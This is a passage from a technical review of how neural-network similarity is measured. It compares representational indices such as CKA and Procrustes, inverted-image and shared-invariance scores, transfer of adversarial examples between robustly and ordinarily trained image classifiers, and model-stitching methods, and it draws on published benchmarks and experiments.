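| Pre-training and fine-tuning seeds, BERT | Sentences with antonyms | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.204 |
| Pre-training and fine-tuning seeds, BERT | Sentences with numbers | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.031 |
| Layer and random seed, ResNet-14 | Probe for CIFAR-100 classes | 0.485 | 0.507 | not computed |
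| Random seed, ResNet-14 | Corrupted CIFAR-10 images | 0.060 | 0.041 | not computed |

The highest correlations come from tests in which the representations differ greatly, such as those from early and late layers. The last row is the most relevant to transfer because it covers whole image classifiers and altered images. The researchers trained 100 copies of ResNet-14 from different random seeds and measured the distances between their representations of ordinary images at each of 14 layers. They then compared these distances with the differences in the copies' accuracy under 19 kinds of corruption, such as noise and altered contrast. The average correlation was close to zero for both CKA and Procrustes.

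This result does not imply the same for adversarial transfer, because a difference in accuracy captures only part of the difference in behaviour. The copies' accuracies may also have been too close together for any index to rank them, which Ding and colleagues suggest as one reason for the weak results in the hardest tests. In the test with misleading word overlap, accuracies ranged from 0 to almost 60%, and every index had a correlation of at least 0.46. Ding and colleagues had computed the representations on ordinary sentences, so in this test the indices did carry information about behaviour on unusual ones.

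Procrustes was the most consistent index across the tests. Ding and colleagues attribute CKA's weaker results to the dominance of high-variance directions, the property behind case B.

### The ReSi benchmark

Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024), in *ReSi*, extended this approach to 24 indices, 14 architectures and seven datasets of images, text and graphs. They compared only the last hidden layer, except in one test of layer order. Two of the six tests are grounded by prediction, meaning that an index should indicate lower similarity for networks whose accuracies or individual outputs differ more. For these two tests, they trained ten networks per dataset that differed only in random seed.

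In the other four tests, the design of the experiment determines which networks or layers should be more similar. Three of them train groups of networks in different ways that should alter what the networks learn. The index should rate networks from the same group as more similar than networks from different groups. In the first, the groups learnt from labels with different amounts of randomisation. In the second, they learnt from inputs containing an artificial shortcut, a feature that reveals the correct label for a set share of examples. The third varied how much the training data had been altered to teach robustness. The fourth test requires the index to rate layers that are close together in one network as more similar than layers far apart.

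The results for ResNet-18 on a 100-class subset of ImageNet show how much the two kinds of test can differ. The Jaccard index in the last column measures, for each input, the share of its nearest neighbours that the two representations have in common.

| Test | CKA | Procrustes | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in accuracy | 0.36 | 0.21 | −0.11 |
| Difference in predicted probabilities | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
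| Randomised labels | 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Shortcut features | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Altered training data | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Order of layers | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The first two rows and the last are rank correlations, and the others measure how well an index separates the groups, where 1 is perfect. CKA perfectly separated networks trained on different labels or shortcuts. But its correlation with differences in predicted probabilities between ordinary copies was only 0.30, which accounts for about 9% of the variance in ranks. These modest correlations are also uncertain, because the ten copies form 45 pairs and each network appears in nine of them.

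No index did well everywhere. Across all tests, CKA ranked first for language models, eighth for image classifiers and eleventh for networks that process graphs. Jaccard was best overall for image classifiers, although CKA matched or beat it on five of the six tests in the table. Procrustes consistently ranked in the upper half. Klabunde and colleagues conclude that researchers should choose an index for the property they want to detect.

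The shortcut test comes closest to testing the idea that attacks fail to transfer when networks use different features. CKA's perfect score on it is encouraging, but the test makes the difference easy to detect. The researchers computed the representations on images with random shortcuts, so a network that relied on the shortcut would group images by it, while the others would group them by content. This difference in grouping changes the relations among inputs throughout the representation, unlike the hidden difference in case B.

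## Adversarially trained networks: more similar inside, less similar in their predictions

The networks in the correlational studies differed in many ways. Adversarial training allows a more controlled comparison, because an experimenter can fix the architecture and training images and vary only the perturbation budget of the adversarial examples. A training budget of 0 gives an ordinary network, and a larger budget gives a network that only larger perturbations can fool. If CKA, agreement and transfer all measured one underlying similarity, raising the training budget should move them in the same direction.

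The experiments below use ℓ₂ training budgets, which for ImageNet networks range from 0 to 3 or 5. With pixel values scaled between 0 and 1, a change of length 3 spread evenly over an ImageNet picture alters each value by about 2 on the usual 0–255 scale. Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures. A ResNet-50 classifies 75.8% of ordinary ImageNet pictures correctly after normal training, but only 62.8% after training with a budget of 3. Accuracy therefore varies with robustness, and it directly affects some of the measures.

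### Inverted images

CKA computed on ordinary photographs can overestimate the similarity of two networks when different features tend to occur together. *A Better Metric of Neural Network Similarity* (Jones, 2022) gives the example of one network with a neuron that detects cats' ears and another with a neuron that detects cats' tails. Most photographs that show one also show the other, so the two neurons are active on nearly the same photographs, and CKA scores the networks as similar even though they detect different features.

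Inverted images are a way to separate such features. The procedure starts with two pictures from different classes, a target t (say, a cat) and a seed s (say, a toucan). The experimenter records the network's representation of the target, Rep(t), at the last layer before the classifier. Gradient descent then changes the seed's pixels to reduce the relative distance between the two representations:

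‖Rep(s) − Rep(t)‖ / ‖Rep(t)‖

In Jones's code this takes 2,000 small steps, with practically no limit on the total change. The network represents the resulting picture almost exactly as it represents the cat. The experimenter makes many such pictures, feeds them to both networks and computes CKA as usual.

Each step changes the image only in ways that bring its representation closer to the target's. For the tail network, only adding a tail to the toucan does this, not adding ears, so the inverted image is a toucan with a cat's tail. The ear network's neuron doesn't respond to this image because it has no ears, so the correlation between the two neurons disappears. The seed has to come from another class, because otherwise it might already contain the features that the network ignores. The search also has to stay close to the seed, because the original photograph of the cat would match the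 representation perfectly but also contains ears.

In the examples that Klabunde and colleagues show, the inverted images of ordinary networks look almost identical to the seed. Those of robust networks contain visible parts of the target, such as the fins and texture of a fish, but not the dark background of the original photograph. An inverted image of an ordinary network therefore resembles an adversarial example made to match another image's representation rather than to cause a misclassification. One reason CKA on such images can be low is that this kind of attack has failed to transfer to the other network, so the measure lies somewhere between ordinary CKA and a transfer rate.

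### "If you've trained one"

In *If you've trained one you've trained them all*, Jones, Springer and colleagues (2022) applied the method to ImageNet networks of different architectures. For nine architectures with ordinary training, CKA averaged 0.67 on ordinary images and was much lower on inverted ones. Similarity between architectures on inverted images rose as robustness increased. They report that a more robust network was more similar to every other architecture, regardless of how robust the other network was.

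They therefore proposed a modified universality hypothesis, in which different architectures converge on similar features under a strong enough robustness constraint. If so, researchers could learn about all such robust networks by analysing one. They also found that the overlap between robust and ordinary networks was asymmetric, so the score depended on which network had produced the inverted images.

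### Shared invariances

A closely related measure appeared at the same time, with a different motivation. Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*, wanted to know whether two networks ignore the same changes. They find an altered input x′ that a reference network represents almost exactly as it represents the original x, then check whether the other network also treats x and x′ alike. They start from random pixels instead of a photograph. Their score, STIR (Similarity Through Inverted Representations), is

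STIR(B given A) = average of CKA( B(X), B(X′) )

where A is the reference network, X is a set of ordinary images and X′ is the matching set of inverted images made with A. Jones regards the two measures as the same, but they differ in one respect. STIR compares network B with itself on two sets of images, while Jones's index compares A with B on the inverted set.

Suppose network A represents each image by two uncorrelated features of equal variance, and network B by only the first of them. Images inverted through A preserve both features, so B's representation does not change and STIR for B given A is 1. Jones's index for the same images is about 0.71, because B lacks one of A's features. Images inverted through B preserve only the first feature, and if the second takes unrelated values with the same variance, STIR for A given B is 0.5. A network that uses fewer features can therefore share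 all the invariances of one that uses more without having the same representation.

Nanda and colleagues tested pairs of ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 starting from different random weights. In the table, agreement is the share of inverted images that both networks assign to the same class.

| Images inverted through | Other network | CKA on ordinary images | STIR | Agreement on inverted images |
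|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 0.967 | 0.605 and 0.562 | 52% and 35% |
| Robust | Robust | 0.937 | 0.934 and 0.939 | 89% and 90% |
| Ordinary | Robust | 0.536 | 0.405 | 14% |
| Robust | Ordinary | 0.536 | 0.509 | 56% |

The first two rows have two values because either network can be the reference. CKA is high for both pairs and slightly lower for the robust pair, whereas STIR is about 0.58 for the standard pair and 0.94 for the robust pair. In this experiment, adversarial training barely changed how similar the two networks were on ordinary images, but it made them much more similar in which changes they ignored.

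The last row suggests that the rise depends on the second network being robust as well as the reference network. When an ordinary network was given images inverted through a robust one, STIR was 0.509, no higher than for two ordinary networks. The rise therefore does not seem to come only from the larger, more recognisable changes that the procedure has to make when it inverts images through a robust network. Two robust networks may still use different features, because a network that is insensitive to most changes will also be insensitive to many of those that do not affect the reference network.

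The STIR score also depends heavily on how the experimenter chooses the inverted images. Nanda and colleagues repeated the test with images that the reference network still represented the same way as the originals, but that the other network represented as differently as possible. STIR then fell below 0.1 for every pair, including the two robust copies of one design. These copies respond almost identically to typical inverted images, but there are others that only one of them can distinguish from the original.

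### The re-test on three datasets

Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich re-tested the modified universality hypothesis in 2025. They used seven convolutional architectures on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, and four on ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The adversarial training budgets were 0, 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 3, except on CIFAR-10, where they stopped at 1 because the images are small. They compared different architectures only within the same dataset and training budget, always at the last layer before the classifier.

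Besides CKA, they used Procrustes, the Jaccard index with ten nearest neighbours, and Representation Topology Divergence (RTD), which compares the topology of the two point clouds. All four measures are unaffected by rotation, reflection, shifts and overall scale.

| Measurement as the training budget rises | ImageNet | ImageNet100 | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representations of ordinary images | More similar | Significant rise only for Jaccard | Significant rise only for Jaccard |
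| Representations of inverted images | More similar | More similar | More similar |

The result of Jones and colleagues therefore holds on ImageNet and does not depend on CKA, although some of the other indices gave lower absolute similarity than the earlier work had reported. On the two smaller datasets, the rise in similarity on ordinary images mostly disappears.

Each of these negative results should be read with caution, for different reasons. On ImageNet100, similarity was high at every training budget, so it had little room to rise, and the four architectures make only six pairs at each budget. On CIFAR-10, similarity was not high, but the networks varied widely in accuracy, from 57% to 86% at a training budget of 1, compared with 53% to 70% for the most robust ImageNet networks. These differences in how well training worked could hide a tendency to converge. The lower maximum budget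 on CIFAR-10 is a less likely explanation, because a change of length 1 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image alters each value by about 4.6 on the scale of 255, more than a change of length 3 does on ImageNet.

The inverted images may also differ from those of the earlier work. Klabunde and colleagues write that they modified each seed "in three steps", whereas Jones's code uses 2,000. If these were single gradient steps, the images probably match their targets less closely, and the absolute scores are not comparable. The comparison also doesn't test part of the original claim, because it includes no pairs of networks with different levels of robustness.

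### Predictions that do not converge

Robust networks are not interchangeable in their predictions. Klabunde and colleagues found that the average agreement rate on ordinary images fell as the training budget rose. They also compared the full predicted probabilities using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the distance between two probability distributions. The probabilities did not converge either, and the scores varied more between pairs of networks at higher robustness.

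Part of the fall in agreement comes from lower accuracy. An ordinary ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 are 69.8% and 75.8% accurate on ImageNet, so their agreement must lie between about 46% and 94%. When the two are adversarially trained with a budget of 3, their accuracies are 53.1% and 62.8%, and their agreement must lie between about 16% and 90%. If each network were right independently of the other, both would be right on 53% of images with ordinary training and 33% with adversarial training, so lower accuracy alone would reduce agreement by around 20 percentage points.

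Klabunde and colleagues checked this and found that agreement among robust networks was well below the maximum their accuracies allow. They note that agreement rises when measured relative to the possible range, although they consider the lower end of that range unrealistic. The results are good evidence that robust networks do not converge on one set of predictions, but weaker evidence that their predictions become less similar, because a pair that makes more mistakes has more chances to disagree.

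On inverted images, by contrast, both agreement and the similarity of predicted probabilities rose with robustness. This held on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, though neither measure reached the level expected of interchangeable networks. Raising the adversarial training budget can therefore make the same networks agree less on photographs but more on images that isolate the features one of them uses.

### The final classifier

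The representations of robust ImageNet networks are more similar than those of ordinary ones, but their predictions agree less. To find out why, Klabunde and colleagues tested whether pairs of networks with a training budget of 3 represented some images differently and therefore classified them differently, which an average over all images could obscure. They computed similarity separately for images on which a pair agreed and images on which it disagreed. CKA, Procrustes and RTD were all higher for the images on which the networks disagreed. The Jaccard index was lower, but by less than one neighbour in ten.

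The remaining possible source of the disagreement was the final layer. The researchers replaced it in each robust network with a new linear layer and trained only that layer on ordinary ImageNet pictures for 30 epochs. The new classifiers lost some robustness and were less accurate than the originals, and lower accuracy typically reduces agreement. But they agreed with one another more than the original classifiers did, and more than ordinary networks do. The exceptions were pairs that included ResNet-18, whose new classifier performed poorly.

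Lower accuracy cannot explain this gain, so the original final layers must have contributed to the disagreement, though it is less clear why. Klabunde and colleagues suggest that earlier layers settle before later ones, so the classifiers receive similar inputs only late in training and have too little time to converge. But retraining also replaced adversarial examples with ordinary pictures and used the same new training recipe for every classifier. Retraining the last layer on adversarial examples would separate the effect of extra time from that of the pictures. Retraining the last layer of ordinary networks would show how much of the gain requires a robust representation.

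Another explanation is possible because CKA gives more weight to high-variance directions. The original classifiers may rely on low-variance directions in which the representations differ, as in case B, while the new ones may rely more on the high-variance directions that the representations share. Comparing the classifiers' weights along each principal component would test this.

### Similarity around a single image

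Ordinary CKA compares how two networks' layers arrange many images. In *Internal Representations of Vision Models Through the Lens of Frames*, Kvinge, Jorgenson and colleagues (2022) apply it to small changes in a single image. They make 19 changes, such as brightness shifts, slight rotations and blurring, and estimate the direction in which each one moves the representation. These directions form the rows of a matrix for each network, and frame CKA is the CKA between the two matrices. Frame CKA needs no inverted images, and it is closer than ordinary CKA to a comparison of input gradients because it measures how a layer responds to small changes in the input.

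Kvinge and colleagues compared a ResNet-50 that had a training budget of 5 to networks with budgets of 0.1, 3 and 5. Frame CKA was higher for the network with a budget of 3 than for the one with 0.1. They present this as confirmation that similarity between architectures grows with robustness, but every network here is a ResNet-50. A budget of 3 is also closer to 5 than 0.1 is, so the result could just mean that networks with similar training are similar. Showing that robustness itself matters would require comparing pairs with equal budgets, such as two separately trained networks at 0.1 and two at 5.

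Frame CKA also covers only the directions the experimenter chooses. Two networks could respond alike to brightness and rotation but differ along an adversarial direction, which resembles none of the 19 chosen. Using another statistic, Kvinge and colleagues found that as the adversarial training budget rose, the layers of a ResNet-50 tended to preserve more of the variety among random-noise directions and slightly less among the natural changes.

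### Slightly robust sources

Transfer rates also change with the training budget, but not steadily. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, made adversarial examples on versions of ResNet-50 with different training budgets and tested them on a range of ordinary networks. The attacks were targeted, so each succeeded only if the target network predicted one particular wrong class out of 1,000, which made accidental successes rare. They argue that a targeted success is better evidence of shared features than an arbitrary error, because both networks must use the altered information in the same way.

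The attacks used 300 steps and an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255 on 1,000 pictures. The same researchers also tested representations. They altered one picture, within the same limit, until the source network represented it like a second picture, and then measured the cosine between the target network's representations of the altered picture and the second one. The altered pictures are in effect inverted images with a tight limit on the change. The researchers averaged each cosine over 9,900 pairs of pictures.

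| Target network | Attack success, source budget 0 | 0.1 | 1 | Representation cosine, source budget 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 77.9% | 84.0% | 67.0% | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| VGG16 | 40.0% | 78.8% | 62.4% | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| ResNet-50 V2 | 15.3% | 64.5% | 59.5% | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| ViT | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
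| CLIP | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.57 |

CLIP is a Transformer-based network trained to match pictures with captions. A training budget of 0.1 is tiny, since an attack that changes every pixel value by 16/255 has an ℓ₂ length of about 24, which is 240 times as large. Yet this slight robustness raised the success rate on every network in the table and more than quadrupled it on ResNet-50 V2. Larger training budgets eventually lowered the success rate again. Springer and colleagues suggest that a very robust source does not use many of the features that ordinary networks rely on, so attacks made on it leave those features unchanged.

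The best training budget depends partly on the attack. The figures above come from attacks that maximise the raw score of the chosen class. Attacks that used cross-entropy, the usual training loss, succeeded on VGG16 9.6%, 59.4% and 69.3% of the time at the same three budgets, so success was higher at 1 than at 0.1. The cosines have no common baseline, so they can be compared within a row but not between rows. With an ordinary source, for example, CLIP has a cosine of 0.53 even though almost no attacks on it succeeded.

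Springer and colleagues conclude that a slightly robust network shares features with every ordinary network they tested, although ordinary networks may not share many with each other. In a workshop paper from the same year, *Uncovering Universal Features* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021), they suggest that studying one slightly robust network may give insight into the features of every ordinary network trained on the same kind of data.

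### Better transfer without greater likeness

A simple model based on the first-order formula shows how far that conclusion holds. Suppose each ordinary network's input gradient is the sum of a shared vector of length 1 and a private vector of length 3, and that the shared vector and all the private vectors are at right angles to one another. Each gradient then has length √10, and the cosine between any two is 0.1. An attack of length ε computed on one network raises another's loss by ε/√10, or about 0.32ε.

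Suppose that slight adversarial training removes one network's private vector and leaves the shared one. An attack made on this robust network then raises the loss of every other network by ε, about three times as much as before. An attack made on any of the others still raises the robust network's loss by 0.32ε. The cosine between its gradient and theirs has risen to 0.32 only because it lost its private vector. It has gained no feature that the others use. The other networks are no more alike than they were. The shared vector accounts for only a tenth of the squared length of each of their gradients, and a researcher who studied the robust network would learn about that tenth. If stronger training also removed half of the shared vector's squared length, the rise in the others' loss from an attack made on the robust network would fall to about 0.71ε, much like the decline that Springer and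 colleagues observed.

A symmetric score such as SAT could miss the change entirely. Suppose adversarial examples made on either of two networks fool the other 40% of the time. If one network becomes slightly robust, its examples might fool the other 75% of the time while the other's examples fool it only 5% of the time, and the average would still be 40%.

The robust source may also be smoother, and smoothness seems to have helped attacks from the regularised classifiers of Demontis and colleagues. Something about the match between source and target must matter as well as the quality of the source, because no single training budget was best for every target. Most convolutional targets were easiest to attack from a source with a budget of about 0.1, while CLIP was easier to attack from one with a budget of 1. Springer and colleagues also attacked robust targets trained with a budget of 3.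 Attacks from ordinary sources did not transfer to these targets, but the success rate rose substantially as the source became more robust.

It is harder to tell from transfer rates whether two robust networks are more alike than two ordinary ones, because robust targets resist attacks from any source. This problem affects the average SAT of 3.15 that Hwang and colleagues found among five robust networks. A fairer comparison would set the maximum perturbation for each target in proportion to the smallest direct attack that fools it, then measure transfer in both directions at each level of robustness.

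## Stitching networks together: agreement and disagreement with adversarial behaviour

Model stitching uses a trained map to join the early layers of one network (the front network) to the late layers of another (the end network). It is another way to compare robust networks with ordinary ones, but the result depends heavily on how the experimenter trains the map.

### Three objectives for the map

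Let F(x) be the front network's activations at the cut for an image x, and G(x) the end network's activations there. The end network's late layers, R, turn G(x) into class probabilities, g(x) = R(G(x)). The stitched network computes R(T(F(x))), where T is the stitching map. T is usually affine (a linear map plus a constant), and in convolutional networks the same T applies at every position in the image. It can mix features but cannot move information between positions.

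Researchers have mainly used three objectives for T.

| Objective | T minimises the average of | What T tries to match |
|---|---|---|
| Hard label matching | cross-entropy( R(T(F(x))), y ) | The correct label |
| Soft label matching | cross-entropy( R(T(F(x))), g(x) ) | The end network's predicted probabilities |
| Direct matching | ‖T(F(x)) − G(x)‖ | The end network's activations at the cut |

Cross-entropy is small when the stitched network gives high probability to the classes that the target favours. Direct matching needs no labels and, with an affine map, reduces to a least-squares problem solvable in one step. Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, group the first two objectives as task loss matching.

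According to *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg, 2026), hard and soft label matching can be too forgiving because T may exploit irregularities in how the end network makes decisions. Direct matching can be too strict because it doesn't account for which activations the later layers use.

An example with a single feature shows both problems. Suppose the end network has a feature that is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, which are equally common, and its late layers output "cat" when the feature exceeds 0.8. The front network has the same feature with added normal noise of variance 1. Direct matching halves the noisy feature, because this gives the smallest squared error. The result averages only 0.5 for cats, so the late layers misclassify most of them and accuracy is about 63%. Training on the labels can add 0.8 to the halved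 feature, which raises accuracy to 84%, the most this feature allows. But the average squared error rises from 0.5 to 1.14, so the stitched network classifies better while matching the end network's activations less closely.

### Early results: separately trained networks fit together

Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, used the correct labels and reported the stitching penalty, which is the stitched network's error minus the end network's error. They trained pairs of networks on CIFAR-10, with the same design but different initial random weights. The designs included ResNets of several widths and depths, a plain convolutional network and a Transformer. Each pair could be stitched at every layer with a penalty of at most about three percentage points, and networks trained on separate sets of images gave a similar result.

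The penalty was also small, at most about five points, for stitching between an ordinary ResNet-50 and versions that had learnt their features from ImageNet pictures without labels. But an untrained front network gave a high penalty, especially at late layers, so T was too simple to learn the task by itself.

CKA between a ResNet-18 trained with labels on CIFAR-10 and one trained without them ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 depending on the layer, while the stitching penalty never exceeded 3%. Bansal and colleagues explain such differences by noting that CKA counts features the task does not need. Adding 1,000 random features to a layer would lower its CKA with the original, but a stitching map could discard them. Bansal and colleagues also value the asymmetry of stitching. Stitching early layers trained on 25,000 images into a network trained on 10,000 improved that network, whereas a symmetric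 index could show only that the two differed.

Csiszárik and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with soft label matching. Stitched ResNet-20 networks were nearly as accurate as the originals, and even stitching after the first layer, which gave the worst result, retained 80% of the end network's accuracy. Direct matching did clearly worse and failed at several layers, though it worked fairly well at many others.

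Csiszárik and colleagues then stitched a network to itself, starting with the identity map, and trained the map to lower CKA between the activations before and after it while preserving accuracy. CKA fell below 0.7 and accuracy hardly changed. When they stitched separately trained ResNets together, CKA between the stitched activations and those of the end network averaged 0.92. By CKA, a single affine map can therefore make a layer less similar to its original self than to the corresponding layer of another network. In a related test, they limited the map to 4, 8 or 16 dimensions. Maps trained on the task outperformed those that kept the directions of highest variance, so a direction's variance was a poor guide to its usefulness to the late layers.

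### Robust and ordinary networks

*On the Functional Similarity of Robust and Non-Robust Neural Representations* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2023) tested whether this compatibility extends to networks that respond very differently to attacks. The main experiments used ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. One robust network classified 84.6% of unaltered images correctly and 56.7% under a direct AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The ordinary networks had over 90% accuracy on unaltered images and 0% under attack.

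Judged by accuracy alone, robust and ordinary networks were compatible at every layer when the map joining them was trained on the correct labels of ordinary images. The stitched networks' accuracy was between that of the two originals.

Transfer rates would lead to a different conclusion, at least for attacks on the robust network. No transferred attack can fool it more often than the worst-case perturbations within the budget. If AutoAttack comes close to that worst case, adversarial examples made on any source network can fool the robust network on at most about a third of the images it normally classifies correctly, however well the two networks stitch together.

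Balogh and Jelasity also attacked the stitched networks directly. When the front network was ordinary, robustness disappeared if the cut came after the first few layers. When the front network was robust and the end network ordinary, the stitched network kept its robustness if the cut was near the output. When both networks were robust, the stitched network lost its robustness if the cut was in the first half.

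The map itself was partly responsible for the loss of robustness. Inserting a map into a single robust network and training only the map for ordinary accuracy raised that accuracy at almost every layer, but could greatly reduce robustness. Both halves came from the same network, so differences between networks cannot explain this loss. An affine map is too weak to turn an untrained network into a good classifier, but it can still change how a trained network responds to attacks.

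The researchers therefore also trained maps on adversarial examples made against the stitched network. Two robust networks could then be stitched at every layer without losing either kind of accuracy. With an ordinary front network and a robust end network, some robustness remained when the cut was close to the input, but none remained from the middle onwards. With a robust front network and an ordinary end network, stitching failed in the early layers but worked well in the last few. In some extreme failures, where the map was trained only on adversarial examples, the stitched network could assign most images to one class, which guarantees about 10% accuracy under any attack when there are ten equally common classes.

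Balogh and Jelasity suggest that late layers are easy to match because they have already grouped images by class. They stitched networks trained on CIFAR-10 to networks trained on photographs of house numbers, another ten-class task, and found that the last layers were still interchangeable. A high stitching score near the output may therefore show only that both networks separate ten classes, regardless of what the classes are or which features the networks use to recognise them.

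### Layers that should not match

In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) found that stitching small ResNets could give high accuracy even between layers far apart, provided the front network's layer came later than the end network's. They suspected that the stitching map was producing activations that differed from those the end network normally receives but happened to lead to similar answers.

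Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, tested this suspicion on ten copies each of ResNet-18 and a small Transformer, trained on CIFAR-10. They repeated Kornblith and colleagues' layer-matching test between copies and added a version within one network, where every layer should be most similar to itself. The figures show how often each measure picked the correct layer.

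| Measure | ResNet-18, same network | ResNet-18, another copy | Transformer, same network | Transformer, another copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 100% | 96.1% | 100% | 34.8% |
| Stitching trained on labels | 63.8% | 35.3% | 24.2% | 10.0% |
| Direct matching, scored by accuracy | 100% | 66.4% | 100% | 11.9% |
| Direct matching, scored by remaining distance | 100% | 92.5% | 100% | 25.2% |

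Chance is 12.5% for the ResNet's eight blocks and 8.3% for the Transformer's twelve. Stitching trained on labels often rated some other layer as more similar to a given layer than the layer itself. Some of these errors may come from near-ties, because the test counts only the top-ranked layer and many cuts gave accuracies close to the maximum. But such near-ties also mean that the measure barely distinguishes distant layers from identical ones.

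Balogh and Jelasity trained a detector for each layer to recognise activations unlike those the layer normally produces. The detectors could separate most activations made by label-trained maps from normal ones almost perfectly. This was true even for some layers stitched to themselves, where the map initially changed nothing. The map was trained only to get correct answers, and it learned to produce unusual activations that made the late layers give them. An attack on internal activations works in much the same way, except that the attacker wants a wrong answer. Direct matching tended to produce normal activations when its similarity score was high.

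Balogh and Jelasity conclude that label-trained stitching can still provide evidence that two representations are not alike. Because the test is easy to pass, a failure means the representations are probably incompatible for that kind of map, unless training the map went wrong. They recommend direct matching as a similarity measure. In tests of the kind designed by Ding and colleagues, the accuracy-based score from direct matching had rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.98 with differences in how useful the representations were to a simple classifier. The correlations for CKA ranged from 0.63 to 0.99.

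### Networks that rely on different cues

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) raise a further criticism in *Functional alignment can mislead*. They trained networks to solve the same task with different visual cues, such as colour. Hard label matching rated the networks as similar, although a network that relies on the wrong cue could fail on new data. They also found that the map could exploit cues that were absent from both networks' training data.

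Athanasiadis and colleagues trace both problems to the fact that ordinary stitching tests only whether the end network can use what the front network has computed. Their test, invariance-aware stitching, adds a requirement in the other direction. If the front network represents two images identically at the cut, the end network should process each image similarly on its own and inside the stitched network. The stitched network must give both images the same answer, because the front network has erased the difference between them. The requirement can therefore hold only if the end network on its own also largely ignores that difference.

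In practice, they make an inverted image x′ for each training image x, starting from random noise as Nanda and colleagues did for STIR. They then train the map on the inverted images. With soft label matching, for example, T minimises the average of:

cross-entropy( R(T(F(x′))), g(x′) ), where F(x′) ≈ F(x)

The front network supplies nearly the same activations as it would for x, but the target is the end network's response to x′. If the end network responds to x and x′ alike, T learns the same map as in ordinary stitching. If not, T learns to associate those activations with an unrelated response, and the stitched network does badly on normal test images. Hard label matching cannot reveal this difference, because its target is still the label of x. The researchers therefore used it as a control, to check that the front network's activations for the inverted images still carried the right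 class information.

They also replaced accuracy as the score. Their agreement probability compares the end network's class probabilities g with the stitched network's probabilities h for the same image:

agreement probability = (g · h) / max( g · g , h · h )

For two classes with g = (0.9, 0.1) and h = (0.6, 0.4), the score is about 0.71, even though both networks predict the first class. Two networks that get the same number of images right, but on different images, would have equal accuracy but low agreement.

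In the main experiment, the end network was a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The front network was a copy of it, a ResNet-18 trained from different random weights, one pretrained without labels, or one trained on images in which the colour of added pixels revealed the class. This last network scored only slightly above chance on normal CIFAR-10 images, so it had learnt little besides the shortcut. Ordinary stitching still gave high similarity in the deep layers for all four, whichever objective the researchers used. Invariance-aware stitching gave a lower score for each successive front network, and the score for the shortcut network quickly fell to chance.

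A second experiment tested whether the map itself would learn a new cue. The front network had learnt ten randomly chosen ImageNet classes at low resolution, and the end network had learnt CIFAR-10. Neither had been trained on images with the coloured pixels, which the researchers added to the CIFAR-10 images they used to train and test the map. They then swapped the pixel patterns between classes in the test images and measured how far agreement dropped. Under ordinary stitching it dropped for every objective, so the map had learnt the shortcut. With the invariance-aware versions of soft label and direct matching, the drop was much smaller and often close to zero.

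### Robust networks again

Athanasiadis and colleagues then compared robust and ordinary networks again, training and scoring the maps separately on ordinary images and on adversarial examples made against the stitched network. On ordinary images, robust and ordinary networks again scored as similar under standard stitching. Invariance-aware stitching showed clear differences between them, and two robust networks were consistently more alike than any other pairing. The same pattern appeared with other architectures and with a 100-class subset of ImageNet. It also agrees with the earlier STIR results, in which only pairs of robust networks largely ignored the same changes.

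The evidence that robust and ordinary networks use different features is therefore stronger than it was in 2023, but the size of the difference is uncertain. The inverted images start as noise, and those produced with an ordinary front network may still look like noise. Such images are unlike anything in the end network's training data, so its response to them may be weak evidence of which features it uses on photographs. The control with hard labels does not address this, because it never uses the end network's response to x′. Starting from photographs of another class, as Jones did, would be a useful check.

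The measured similarity also depends on the choice of objective. Direct matching generally gave the lowest similarity. Soft label matching gave higher similarity in Transformers but exploited new cues more, and on the larger ImageNet task it failed to recover a good match even between a Transformer and a copy of itself. Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that there is no independent standard of functional similarity for judging these methods. They relied instead on cases where most people would expect a certain order, such as a shortcut network scoring lower than an ordinary copy.

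### How stitching and transfer differ

Ordinary stitching uses only natural images, so it can miss any difference that natural images do not reveal. That is why the stitched networks in case B score almost perfectly even though no attack transfers. A transfer test measures whether two networks are sensitive to the same changes, using images changed slightly in the direction to which the source is most sensitive. Invariance-aware stitching measures whether they ignore the same changes, using images that may be changed a great deal, but only in ways the front network ignores.

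Attacks can transfer between two networks in both directions even when one network is sensitive to small changes that do not affect the other. Suppose two linear classifiers, A and B, have gradients of length 1 with a cosine of 0.3 between them, and a change of 1 in the score is enough to cause an error. An attack of length 5 on A changes B's score by 1.5, so it transfers, and so does the reverse attack. SAT would give the pair its maximum score. But a step of length 1.05 at right angles to A's gradient can change B's score by 1 without changing A's. A smaller perturbation budget would make the transfer test stricter, since an attack of length 3 on A changes B's score by only 0.9 and fails to transfer.

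No published study appears to correlate stitching scores with transfer rates over many pairs of networks. The two studies of robust networks report robust accuracies, but these come from attacks on the stitched network itself. They measure how fragile the combination is, and an example that fools it might not fool either of the original networks.

Such a study would need to use networks of similar ordinary accuracy and measure both stitching and transfer in each direction. It should include direct matching and invariance-aware stitching as well as label-trained maps, with layers chosen in advance. It should also set perturbation budgets relative to each target's threshold and account for each network appearing in many pairs.

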